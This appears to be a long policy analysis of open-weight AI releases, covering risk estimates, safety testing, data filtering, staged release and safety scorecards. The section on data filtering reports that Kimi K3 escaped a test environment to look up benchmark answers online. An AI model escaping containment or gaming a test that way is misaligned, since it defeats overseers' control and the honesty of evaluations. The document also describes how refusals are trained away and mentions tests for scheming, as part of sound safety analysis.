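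As Stoica argues, the effect of a release also depends on how soon another company would have published an equally capable model. If that would have taken four more months, the release in the left-hand column adds 20 break-ins a year for only those four months, or about seven in total.

When developers assess marginal risk one release at a time, they can miss how the risk adds up. Suppose there are 200 break-ins a year, and five companies then publish models in turn, each a little more capable than the last and each adding 20 break-ins a year. Every company can truthfully say that its own model added little to what was already available, but together they have raised the yearly total to 300. A government that wants to limit the total has to consider the releases together, and perhaps set a level of ability beyond which developers can't justify a release by comparing it to the previous model.

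### The letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 set off a political fight. It performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American models through distillation (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter that warned Washington against "premature restrictions". Google and OpenAI signed later, over the weekend of 25 July. This left Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

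Critics were already accusing the closed developers of trying to shut out competition. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on.

Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression, which it could do whether or not the weights were public. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China, stop large-scale distillation,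 and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

He agreed with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, and wanted tests before release to settle the matter. Tests can show what a model can do, but they can't fully settle whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it, since that depends on how quickly people repair software or produce vaccines.

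Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open-weight models, and the export controls Amodei supports would cost it sales. Microsoft and Google rent out computers that customers use to run these models. Anthropic earns its money by selling access to Claude, so a free model of similar quality threatens it directly. Measures against distillation would protect its product, and strict testing could slow its competitors.

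Amodei's opposition to a ban is less convenient for Anthropic, because by his own account a ban would have protected American AI companies from competition. That counts somewhat in his favour, but he doesn't give up much by opposing the ban, since he could still ask for other measures that would help the company.

OpenAI's behaviour shows that a signature may reveal little. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a position that put them at odds with researchers and start-ups. Within days, OpenAI signed Huang's letter. On 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models whose cyber capabilities were at or near the best available. These positions can be consistent, because a company can oppose early restrictions and still worry about a particular model. But a company gives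 up almost nothing by signing a letter that leaves it free to say all this.

### Why people who care about safety disagree

Two people who want to prevent disasters can accept all the evidence on GLM-5.3 and still disagree about whether Z.ai should have published it, partly because they have different disasters in mind. One might fear a future in which three companies and a government control all the powerful AI, expect defenders to adapt, and believe that a similar model would have appeared by Christmas anyway. The other might worry most about engineered diseases, think that even a four-month delay could save lives, and trust a supervised company more than millions of unknown users.

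Better evidence could narrow some of this disagreement. The case for publishing would be stronger if hospitals suffered fewer computer break-ins in the year after capable open-weight models spread, and if software companies could trace the drop to fixing flaws those models had found. But people could accept that evidence and still disagree about how to weigh a small chance of a pandemic against a small chance of tyranny.

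Hedlin accepts the dangers of open weights but still wants more of them. He argues that if the United States stopped releasing open-weight models, the world would be left with Chinese models that may be more dangerous. He thinks the United States could develop safeguards that are harder to remove and share them with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He adds that the two countries could more easily agree on rules that bound them equally if both had leading open-weight models.

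His plan relies on safeguards that still have to be developed. Even if they work, a criminal can ignore the safer American model and download GLM-5.3. The plan could do more to prevent accidents among ordinary users, and to influence what other developers publish, than to stop people who already mean harm.

Openness should therefore not, by itself, count for or against a company's commitment to safety. An observer who always rewards it will give Z.ai credit for publishing a model it had trained to find security flaws, while one who always penalises it will mark Ai2 down for OLMo, a much weaker model published so that researchers can study it. Both observers would be grading companies on whether they agree with them about openness.

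A fairer test is whether a company's decisions fit its stated beliefs and the abilities of the particular model. A company that says defenders will benefit most should be able to explain which defenders, and what its tests found. If a company says open weights are too dangerous, it should be just as worried about theft of its own. Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners. The partners' findings, and whether any result could have stopped the release, would reveal more about Z.ai's caution than the release itself.

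## What distinguishes a careful release of model weights?

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its gpt-oss models to do more safety tests. It trained a version to perform malicious tasks and measured how dangerous the result was. Within weeks of the release in August, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, researchers at a Brussels think tank, make this comparison in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. They grant that both companies may have judged their models safe too, but outsiders had to trust that judgment.

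Most precautions have to come before publication, because the developer can't withdraw the weights afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer. Researchers from both Hugging Face and AISI worked on it, so it isn't the work of one side in the dispute over open weights.

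### Testing the model as an attacker could change it

An ordinary safety test measures how a model behaves as its developer made it. The model passes if it refuses to help with an attack. But people who have the weights can train the refusals away, so passing shows little about what a determined criminal could do with the model. A careful developer therefore trains the refusals out of a copy and tests that copy before releasing the weights.

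*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI tested gpt-oss before its release. They fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two fields where they most wanted to know the worst case. The biology version could also search the web. They then compared the altered models with other companies' open-weight models and leading closed models on the same tests. Even after this training, gpt-oss did no better than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and didn't substantially advance what open-weight models could already do. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

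This was a demanding test, because OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than most criminals. But people can keep improving altered copies for years with better methods and tools, so the result isn't a permanent upper limit. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI can ban people who misuse o3 but not people who have downloaded gpt-oss. The comparison with other open-weight models is more useful, but "substantially" is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI made that judgement itself.

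In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for hostile purposes before release. They explain that such tests are hard to compare because results depend on the training data and settings the testers choose, and because fine-tuning is only one way to alter a model. Merging it with another model or compressing it may also weaken its safeguards, and researchers have studied these methods much less. Without a standard procedure, one company may test a model far less severely than another and report the result in the same words.

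Thinking Machines, the start-up led by Mira Murati, ran a similar fine-tuning study on Inkling, a model it published in July 2026. Nvidia's page for the model also lists tests on versions with the refusals suppressed. In Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company describes its other tests. Its own staff examined what Inkling knew about weapons and hacking and whether it could put that knowledge to use. They also paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and using text, images and sound. Four outside organisations had early access:

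- Scale AI looked for ways to make the model break its rules.
- Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide.
- FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when someone was testing it.

In the company's own tests, Inkling was in line with other open-weight models, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk to what those models already posed. This is a modest claim, because if those models are dangerous, Inkling is too.

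Anyone with the skill and hardware can repeat these tests after a release, but until then outsiders have to rely on the developer and any testers it gives access to. Naming the testers helps, because a named organisation can contradict a misleading summary if its contract allows. A single fine-tuning attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues, but a study like OpenAI's needs specialists and far more computing. The company could lose the most from a bad result, which would leave it with a finished model that it shouldn't publish.

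### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous information it has already learned. Removing that information from the training data is meant to keep the model from learning it at all, which should be harder to undo. Models get most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and developers have great difficulty removing it later.

The difference appears when people tamper with models. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can usually reverse refusal training and "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, within dozens of fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the weights. In independent tests, the best such defences have lasted several hundred steps. Some models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps, but that may still delay attackers only briefly, because a few thousand steps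 can take little compute.

Filtering can also take little computing power. A 2025 study led by O'Brien used a filter that needed less than 1% of the computing power of the training that followed, though it removed many harmless documents too. Filtering seems to work best when the developer removes material on a whole scientific field. It works less well on niche topics or general habits such as rudeness, and it had no useful effect when Wallace's team tried a version of it on gpt-oss. O'Brien's team also found that a model trained on filtered data could answer questions about biological threats when given a suitable textbook or paper. An attacker could connect a filtered model to a search engine, and nobody has measured how much of the missing knowledge a large model would recover that way on realistic tasks.

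Hacking is a difficult case because the skills used to attack a program also help its owner write and defend it. Moonshot tried filtering anyway with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account. The model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot trained it further. The company traced this to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and to security exercises in later training. It removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

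Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. In each task, the model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. The scores for K3 and DeepSeek come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

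| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro still gained 47.7 points over K3, compared with the 57.2 it would have gained without the removal, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. One likely reason is that K3.1 Pro was made by training K3 further, so it would have kept whatever K3 had learned about security. Another is that a model good enough at general programming can work out a lot of hacking for itself.

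An outside test supports the view that the published model is still very capable. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June to a restricted group of users. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so AISI didn't need to remove any safeguards. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

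The uncut version might have done even better, so AISI's result doesn't show that the removal failed. Outsiders can't check this because they have only the published version, and they can't check the 90.5% figure either. Moonshot still deserves credit, as Maier argues, for reporting both numbers, which developers rarely do. The two scores make the precaution look modest, and a company interested only in publicity could have announced the removal and left out the measurement.

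For the removal, Moonshot gave up some performance that security firms would have paid for and used computing power to train a second version for comparison. Moonshot may also have had political reasons. A week before the launch, China proposed restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot had presumably started the work before then, though it may have expected the rules. The White House had also accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. These pressures make the removal weaker evidence of Moonshot's motives, but they don't make the model more dangerous.

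The precaution also covers only one kind of danger. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Less training in writing exploits may make a model worse at escaping, but it doesn't necessarily make the model less likely to try.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and decides at each step whether to continue. It might first run the model on its own servers, then let customers fine-tune it there, then let approved researchers download it, and finally publish the weights.

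*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes making these steps depend on tested risk. Developers could still release most models straight to the public. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, they would restrict downloads to researchers with suitable credentials, much as UK Biobank restricts access to its medical data. Other people could experiment with a model in a "sandbox" without getting its weights. Özcan and her colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

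Hosting a model before releasing its weights lets the developer see how people try to use it. Casper and colleagues add that a developer offering fine-tuning at this stage may not want to block harmful training data, because it would learn more from watching realistic misuse. But a patient criminal can wait until the weights are released. If downloads are restricted to certain researchers, one careless or dishonest researcher can still make the weights public.

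Technical compromises between open and closed release aren't ready for large models. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, but attackers can often reconstruct a small missing part, and constant communication between the two parts slows the model down. A developer could also publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only with inputs the developer has processed, but current methods can handle models with only tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

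The public dates of a staged release show something about how seriously the developer took it. When Thinking Machines launched Inkling on 15 July, it also previewed a smaller version and said it would release its weights after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) dates that release to 30 July. Moonshot also had a hosted stage, but its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised on launch day that the weights would follow by 4 November, 12 days after the model went online.

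A fixed date suggests that Moonshot didn't expect to learn anything in those 12 days that would change its mind, although it could have postponed, and customers like to know when a product is coming. Still, "after testing" leaves more room to respond to a bad result than "by 4 November", though neither phrase specifies what would have counted as a bad result.

Releasing a model in stages costs money for servers, monitoring and checking applicants, and the company loses users who go to a faster rival. Thinking Machines adds that the stages have to move quickly, because defenders who spend a year studying one model may learn little about the models attackers are using by then.

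### Documentation

Documentation makes other precautions easier to judge and copy. Thinking Machines published a model card for Inkling and a summary of its training data. The Irish research group AIAL graded the summary within four days of the date on it. AIAL's *Inkling* (2026) gave the whole summary 100% for completeness but gave its general information only 46% for clarity. By contrast, Nvidia notes that the model card for Kimi K3 doesn't disclose the pre-training datasets or how Moonshot collected and labelled them.

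Even when a company has taken a precaution, missing details make it harder for others to learn from it. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered out and how much computation this took, so researchers can't tell why filtering worked for one model and failed for another. According to Maier, Moonshot's launch post also gives no details of the training data. Without such details, another company that wanted to copy the filtering would have to work out for itself what to remove.

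Anyone can check whether a document exists and covers a topic, but it is harder to check whether it is true, especially when it describes training data that nobody outside the company can see. Writing it costs little compared with training the model, but a full account may help competitors or invite copyright lawsuits. Some secrecy is also justified on safety grounds. OpenAI published the results of its worst-case study but sensibly withheld the altered versions of gpt-oss, which were the most dangerous versions it could make.

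### Help for defenders

The same model can do more harm in a world that isn't ready for it. Thinking Machines therefore asks two questions about a release: "Is the model safe?" and "Is the ecosystem ready?" The ecosystem is ready when organisations can repair their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers have developed AI tools to help organisations do this. The company says it will give defenders access to capable models and work with safety researchers. If defences improve, it may publish a model it had held back.

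The second question, about readiness, had less influence on the Inkling decision. Inkling wasn't among the most capable models, so the company mainly considered whether it would add to the risk that existing open-weight models already posed. It also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Readiness will matter more if the company builds a model more capable than every other open model, and the company would then need a way to measure it.

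One possible measure is how many known flaws people have fixed. Maintainers have fixed few of the flaws that Anthropic reported, so a developer that waited for defenders to catch up might wait a long time. It could instead give defenders the model a fixed period before release, as Z.ai did for selected partners before publishing GLM-5.3. Moonshot argues that open weights help people check old software that rarely gets a security review. That may be true, but attackers get the weights on the same day those people do.

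Outsiders can verify early access for defenders more easily than most precautions, because defenders can confirm whether they had it and whether it was useful. The developer pays for staff and free computing time, while much of the benefit goes to strangers. No single company can pay for all of the work. Özcan and colleagues want companies that make DNA to order to screen requests more strictly, and power grid operators to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, which a model developer can encourage but can't do itself.

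### A stated condition for not publishing

Testing has little effect on safety if the company will release the weights whatever the result. If the company states its conditions for release beforehand, readers know which results would prevent it. The three companies used different standards, and the difference matters more than it seems from the wording.

| Company | Standard | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
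| OpenAI | No substantially greater danger | Open-weight and closed models |
| Thinking Machines | No material added risk | Existing open-weight models |
| Moonshot | No extension of "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" | Closed models |

Moonshot's standard is the loosest of the three. It allows a company to publish a model far better at hacking than any other open model, as long as some closed model is better. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's result roughly fits this claim, since K3.1 Pro matched a model from June and Anthropic had stronger ones by then. But when Moonshot published the weights, people whom Anthropic would have turned away got a model of about the same ability.

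Under Thinking Machines' standard, whether the release of K3.1 Pro was acceptable depends on the test. Moonshot tested whether a model could exploit one known flaw. DeepSeek's open-weight model was already slightly better at this than K3.1 Pro, so by that measure the release added little. AISI tested whether a model could carry out a long attack across many networked machines, and K3.1 Pro reached a level no open-weight model had reached before. A company that chooses both the standard and the test can usually find a combination that permits the release.

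All three standards also change over time, because they compare a model with whatever else exists. Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI's decision for this reason and because nobody outside the company oversaw it. They want shared thresholds, and *Beyond the Binary* proposes that government AI safety institutes help develop them. The report gives a 2025 example of the problem. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek freely published an update to R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but there was no common test to settle the question.

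A fixed condition would be easier to check. A company could promise not to publish any model that completes a particular simulated attack in more than one of ten attempts, and let AISI run the test. The promise would not restrict the company until a model failed, and then it might have to withhold its most valuable release of the year. All three cases here ended in publication, so none of them shows what the company would do if a model failed. OpenAI's delay comes closest, because the company postponed the release before it knew the results of the extra tests.

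### The burden on small developers

These precautions are easier for rich companies. Suppose a thorough set of tests costs $2 million. That adds 1% to the cost of a model that took $200 million to train, but 40% to one that took $5 million. A small developer may also employ no biologists and have no influence with busy outside testers. If governments required every precaution for every model, large companies could comply, but many smaller competitors would have to stop publishing model weights.

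The best reply is that the precautions should depend on what the model can do. A university that publishes a small model for translating Welsh doesn't need a worst-case study in biology, and a short screening test would be enough to show this. *Beyond the Binary* likewise expects open access to remain appropriate for most models. This reply becomes weaker as small models improve, because cheap models may eventually do what only expensive ones can do now. But a model that could do those things would be dangerous however small its developer's budget.

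Developers can also share much of the work. Reusing a filter for dangerous biology papers takes far less work than inventing one, and researchers have already published two sets of tools for testing how models respond to tampering, though Casper and colleagues consider them incomplete. Government institutes can run tests that a start-up couldn't afford. Thinking Machines shows that a company can do a good deal with its first model, although it isn't a typical start-up because it has Nvidia as a partner.

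If a developer finds out at the end of training that its training-data filter didn't work, it may have to train the model again from the beginning. A small company might not survive that expense, though a large one might. Developers who only fine-tune someone else's model should have less to do, because the original developer made the main decision about risk. They still need to repeat some tests, since fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards even when its purpose is harmless.

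### Questions to ask of any release

- Did the developer test versions with the safeguards trained away, and for which dangers?
- Who outside the company tested the model before release, and are they free to publish what they found?
- If the developer removed dangerous material, how much ability did the published model lose, and how much does it still have?
- Did the developer set the publication date before it had the test results?
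- How long did defenders have the model before everyone else, and what did they fix in that time?
- Which result would have stopped the release, and did the company write it down before testing?

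## How do safety scorecards treat open releases?

Many people rely on scorecards that grade companies on safety, because few have time to question every company about every release. Every scorecard treats open weights in some way, even if only by leaving them out. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers openness in several places, and its July 2026 edition gave the three companies with open flagship models some of the lowest scores.

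### How the AI Safety Index works

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, nearly all of them professors, then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. Grades range from 0 points for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get a company's score.

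The experts graded each domain as a whole, and no indicator had a fixed weight within its domain. One expert might have based a grade mainly on benchmark results and another mainly on lawsuits. The institute wanted the experts to judge for themselves what mattered most, and it keeps their individual grades confidential. As a result, outsiders can't tell how much any one indicator counted, including those about open weights.

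| Company | Score | Flagship weights published | Own safety framework | Returned the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Yes | No | No |
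| Mistral | 0.33 | Yes | No | No |

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The column on weights describes each company's flagship model in June, so it excludes OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma.

### Where open weights count for and against a company

The same release can affect a company's grades in three places.

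| Indicator | Domain | Effect of publishing the flagship's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning | Current Harms | Counts against the company, because users can train the safeguards away |
| User Privacy | Current Harms | Counts for it, because users can run the model on their own machines |
| Supporting External Safety Research | Existential Safety | Counts for it, because researchers get "de facto deep access" |

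This is consistent, since a release can do all three things, but the entries are uneven. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta's frontier weights as protected in the fine-tuning table, then lists them as available for private hosting in the privacy table two pages later. Both entries are about Muse Spark, which was closed, so the second is probably left over from when Llama was Meta's flagship. The privacy table also seems to have no entry on private hosting for Mistral, which should have had a "yes".

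Smaller open models get uneven treatment too. The fine-tuning table lists a lack of tamper-resistant safeguards for older open models from Meta, xAI and Alibaba, but not for gpt-oss or Gemma. Alibaba gets credit for research access through its open Qwen models, while the OpenAI and Google entries in the same table omit gpt-oss and Gemma. The fine-tuning entry for OpenAI also omits the company's worst-case study of gpt-oss, which is the best published evidence on the indicator's question.

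In theory, a company could publish its weights and still score well on the fine-tuning indicator, which makes an exception for tamper-resistant controls. But these controls currently only delay attackers, so the exception doesn't yet help any company. A company risks less by publishing no information about fine-tuning or its policy on weights, because the institute then treats its model as not publicly accessible.

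"Protected" means only that a company hasn't published its weights. The institute says it can't assess how well companies guard their weights against theft, because they rarely disclose this, so a closed company with poor security would get the same entry as one with excellent security.

### Do open companies score worse?

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral average 0.56, and the other six companies average 1.63. Chance is a poor explanation, since only three of the 84 possible groups of three companies have an average this low. But with so few companies, we can't separate the effect of openness from everything else these three have in common.

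Other ways of dividing the nine companies produce gaps that are just as large:

| Companies in the lower group | Lower group's average | Average of the rest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published their flagship's weights (3) | 0.56 | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| Had no safety framework of their own (4) | 0.64 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| Didn't return the survey (4) | 0.58 | 1.83 | 1.25 |

All three open companies lacked a framework, and two of the three skipped the survey. Both omissions lower a company's grades directly, because Safety Frameworks is a whole domain and returning the institute's survey is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing. A company that doesn't answer the survey also gives the experts less evidence about matters such as whistleblowing and outside testing.

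The four companies without frameworks, three of them Chinese, are also the only ones based outside the United States, if Google DeepMind counts as part of Google. The institute says that Chinese companies work under binding rules and official standards, and that this may partly explain why they publish fewer voluntary promises. It gave the experts a summary of those rules to make the comparison fairer, but they still have less to assess when a company mainly follows the law than when it writes its own policy.

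The groups also change as companies publish or withhold models. By August, Alibaba had published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. If the scores had stayed the same, the open companies would then have been exactly the four without frameworks, and it would have been impossible to distinguish the two explanations by calculation.

Comparing the gap across domains is a better test of whether openness itself lowered the scores. If the experts marked companies down for publishing weights, the gap should be widest in the domains where publishing weights is part of the evidence. The averages below are approximate because they convert the published letter grades back into numbers.

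| Domain | Indicators | Three open companies | Other six | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 0.23 | 1.73 | 1.50 |
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 0.00 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | 0.00 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Current Harms | 9 | 0.80 | 1.52 | 0.72 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The gaps are smallest in the two domains that account for open weights. In Existential Safety, this is partly because every company did badly, with six of the nine getting an F. But in Current Harms, which includes the fine-tuning indicator, Z.ai got a C-, ahead of Meta and xAI, whose flagship models are closed.

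The institute's scoring method also limits how large a penalty could be. Each domain makes up a sixth of the total, so a penalty within Current Harms would have to lower that domain's grade by 6.4 points to produce a gap of 1.07, which is impossible on a 4.3-point scale.

Suppose instead that every expert gave equal weight to every indicator in a domain, and to every part of an indicator. Compare two companies that are alike except that one publishes its weights. The open company gets 0 instead of 4 on fine-tuning, which is one of nine indicators. It gets 4 instead of 0 on private hosting, which is half of another of the nine. It also gets 4 instead of 0 on research access, which is one of three parts of an indicator in a domain with four. The effect on its total score is

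$$\frac{1}{6}\left(-\frac{4}{9}+\frac{2}{9}+\frac{4}{12}\right)\approx +0.02$$

With these weights, publishing would raise the score very slightly. The experts' real weights are unknown, but the Fs in Existential Safety suggest that they gave little credit for research access. If they gave no credit for research access or private hosting, publishing would lower the score by 0.07 points. Both effects are far too small to explain a gap of 1.07.

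Z.ai published its flagship's weights and Alibaba didn't, yet they scored 0.88 and 0.87 and got the same letter grade in five of the six domains. The comparison is imperfect because only Z.ai returned the survey, but the evidence sheets also list survey answers on emergency planning under Alibaba's name. These may be Z.ai's answers, in which case Alibaba got credit for another company's work.

The other comparison is over time. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), Meta scored 1.06 and Z.ai, then listed as Zhipu AI, scored 0.62. Meta's flagship was still an open Llama model. A year later, Meta had closed its flagship and Z.ai had an open one, and both companies had gained 0.26 points. The match is partly luck, because Meta had also rewritten its safety framework and the institute had added indicators. Still, closing its best model didn't give Meta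 any obvious advantage.

None of this shows that the open companies are careful. DeepSeek earned an F in four domains and Mistral in five, and the institute found no qualifying safety research from any of the three open companies. But the grades don't support the claim that publishing weights makes these companies careless, or that it is a sign of carelessness. Open developers also don't score lower on every scorecard. In Stanford CRFM's transparency index, the open-weight developers outscored the closed ones in every domain.

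### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last in the index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the company responded that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own. It said that businesses using its models can fine-tune them as they choose and add whatever safety controls they need. It also said that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is a risk, and that open models are the check on that power because outsiders can examine them.

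Openness alone doesn't explain Mistral's low score, since Z.ai scored more than twice as high with an equally open flagship. Most of what Mistral lacks is unrelated to releasing its weights. At a 2024 summit in Seoul it promised to publish a safety framework but still hadn't done so, whereas Meta published one while its flagship was open. Mistral could also have returned the survey or written a whistleblowing policy without withholding any model.

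Openness also doesn't easily explain the benchmark results. AIR-Bench, a Stanford test, measures how often a model refuses requests that break common laws and company policies. Of the eight models with results, Mistral's scored lowest, at 0.40, and Z.ai's scored highest, at 0.94, although both companies had published their weights. The test used the models without any hostile fine-tuning.

Mistral's point about controls applies to its customers, who have good reasons to add them, but it does not address the fine-tuning indicator, which is about people who want to remove the safeguards.

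Mistral has a stronger case on some other points. A company gets no credit in the Information Sharing domain for publishing its weights, code or training data. The domain's ten indicators cover system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot), rules for model behaviour, signatures on voluntary agreements, incident reports and public policy. Leaving out the weights is defensible, but training data can show what precautions a company took.

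Some indicators also apply fully only when the company runs the model itself. A company can publish its own system prompt but not the ones its customers write, and people who download a model can remove a watermarking step. This puts open releases at only a limited disadvantage, since Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all run their own chat services and could meet these standards there.

The index scores also depend partly on opinions. One indicator covers whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks from AI, and the experts criticised Mistral's leaders for playing those risks down. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Someone who thinks these dangers are exaggerated will see Mistral's low marks as a disagreement rather than a failing. That would be a reason to discount part of its score,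 but not its 0.40 on AIR-Bench.

### The dispute over AI Lab Watch

A similar complaint about an earlier scorecard had more success. AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman launched in 2024, had a category for deployment, meaning how a company makes its models available. A critic whose organisation had co-sponsored a California AI safety bill found it odd that the category seemed to penalise companies for publishing weights at all, because it wasn't clear that publishing the models of the time was bad. He added that Meta did weigh risks and benefits, since it had held back some image and video models over concerns about deepfakes.

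A second commenter, who had given Stein-Perlman feedback before the launch, first thought this criticism was wrong, then reread the criteria and agreed. The category's opening criterion was reasonable, since a company could meet it by keeping its strongest models private or by naming a test result that would make it stop publishing weights. But later criteria required specific measures, such as checking customers' identities and acting against those who break the rules. No company can consistently enforce such measures with a model that anyone can download, so an open developer with an excellent policy would still have lost points.

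Stein-Perlman accepted that the criteria were flawed and that parts of his site wrongly implied companies had to keep their weights private. He doubted that a correction would change any company's score at the time. He suggested that a company without identity checks could still earn those points if it showed it was ready to introduce them once its models reached a stated level of danger, provided that level wasn't too high. He also suggested that a risky release might earn full marks if the company explained that it wanted to alert people to what AI could do.

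The second commenter pointed out that this kind of repair could let companies earn points just by promising to act later. He thought promises shouldn't count at all for the security of weights. A scorecard that requires particular measures is therefore unfair to companies whose models don't need them yet, but if it accepts plans instead, companies can easily satisfy it with promises.

Stein-Perlman later replaced the scorecard. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he says he redid the content from scratch, but he doesn't mention open weights or the earlier complaint, so it's unclear from the announcement whether he fixed the problem. A reader asked him what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. This matters especially for open releases, because a company can't tell from a percentage whether it lost points for publishing a model or for failing to test it.

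### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, avoids most of this problem by grading documents instead of releases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

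These ratings have no general penalty for openness, because a company can publish a model's weights and still write a good framework. Meta scored 21% for a framework it wrote while its flagship model had open weights, just ahead of Google DeepMind's 20%. AI Lab Watch also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored explicit promises, where Meta did fairly well, while other scorecards also count things like safety research and model cards. We therefore can't tell from Meta's 5% whether AI Lab Watch was still marking it down for open weights.

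Openness affects SaferAI's ratings mainly through "containment", or security against theft of the weights. Containment matters even for a company that gives its weights away, because it still needs to protect models before release, and the models it decides not to publish need protection most. Meta got 75% for stating how tightly it would restrict access at each level of danger, but 10% for describing the security measures that would achieve this. The low mark seems fair, since a promise to withhold a dangerous model does little good if someone can steal it.

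The raters also found a gap in Meta's promise to stress-test its safeguards against misuse. The promise covered only models that Meta wasn't considering for external release, so it would exclude any model Meta planned to release openly.

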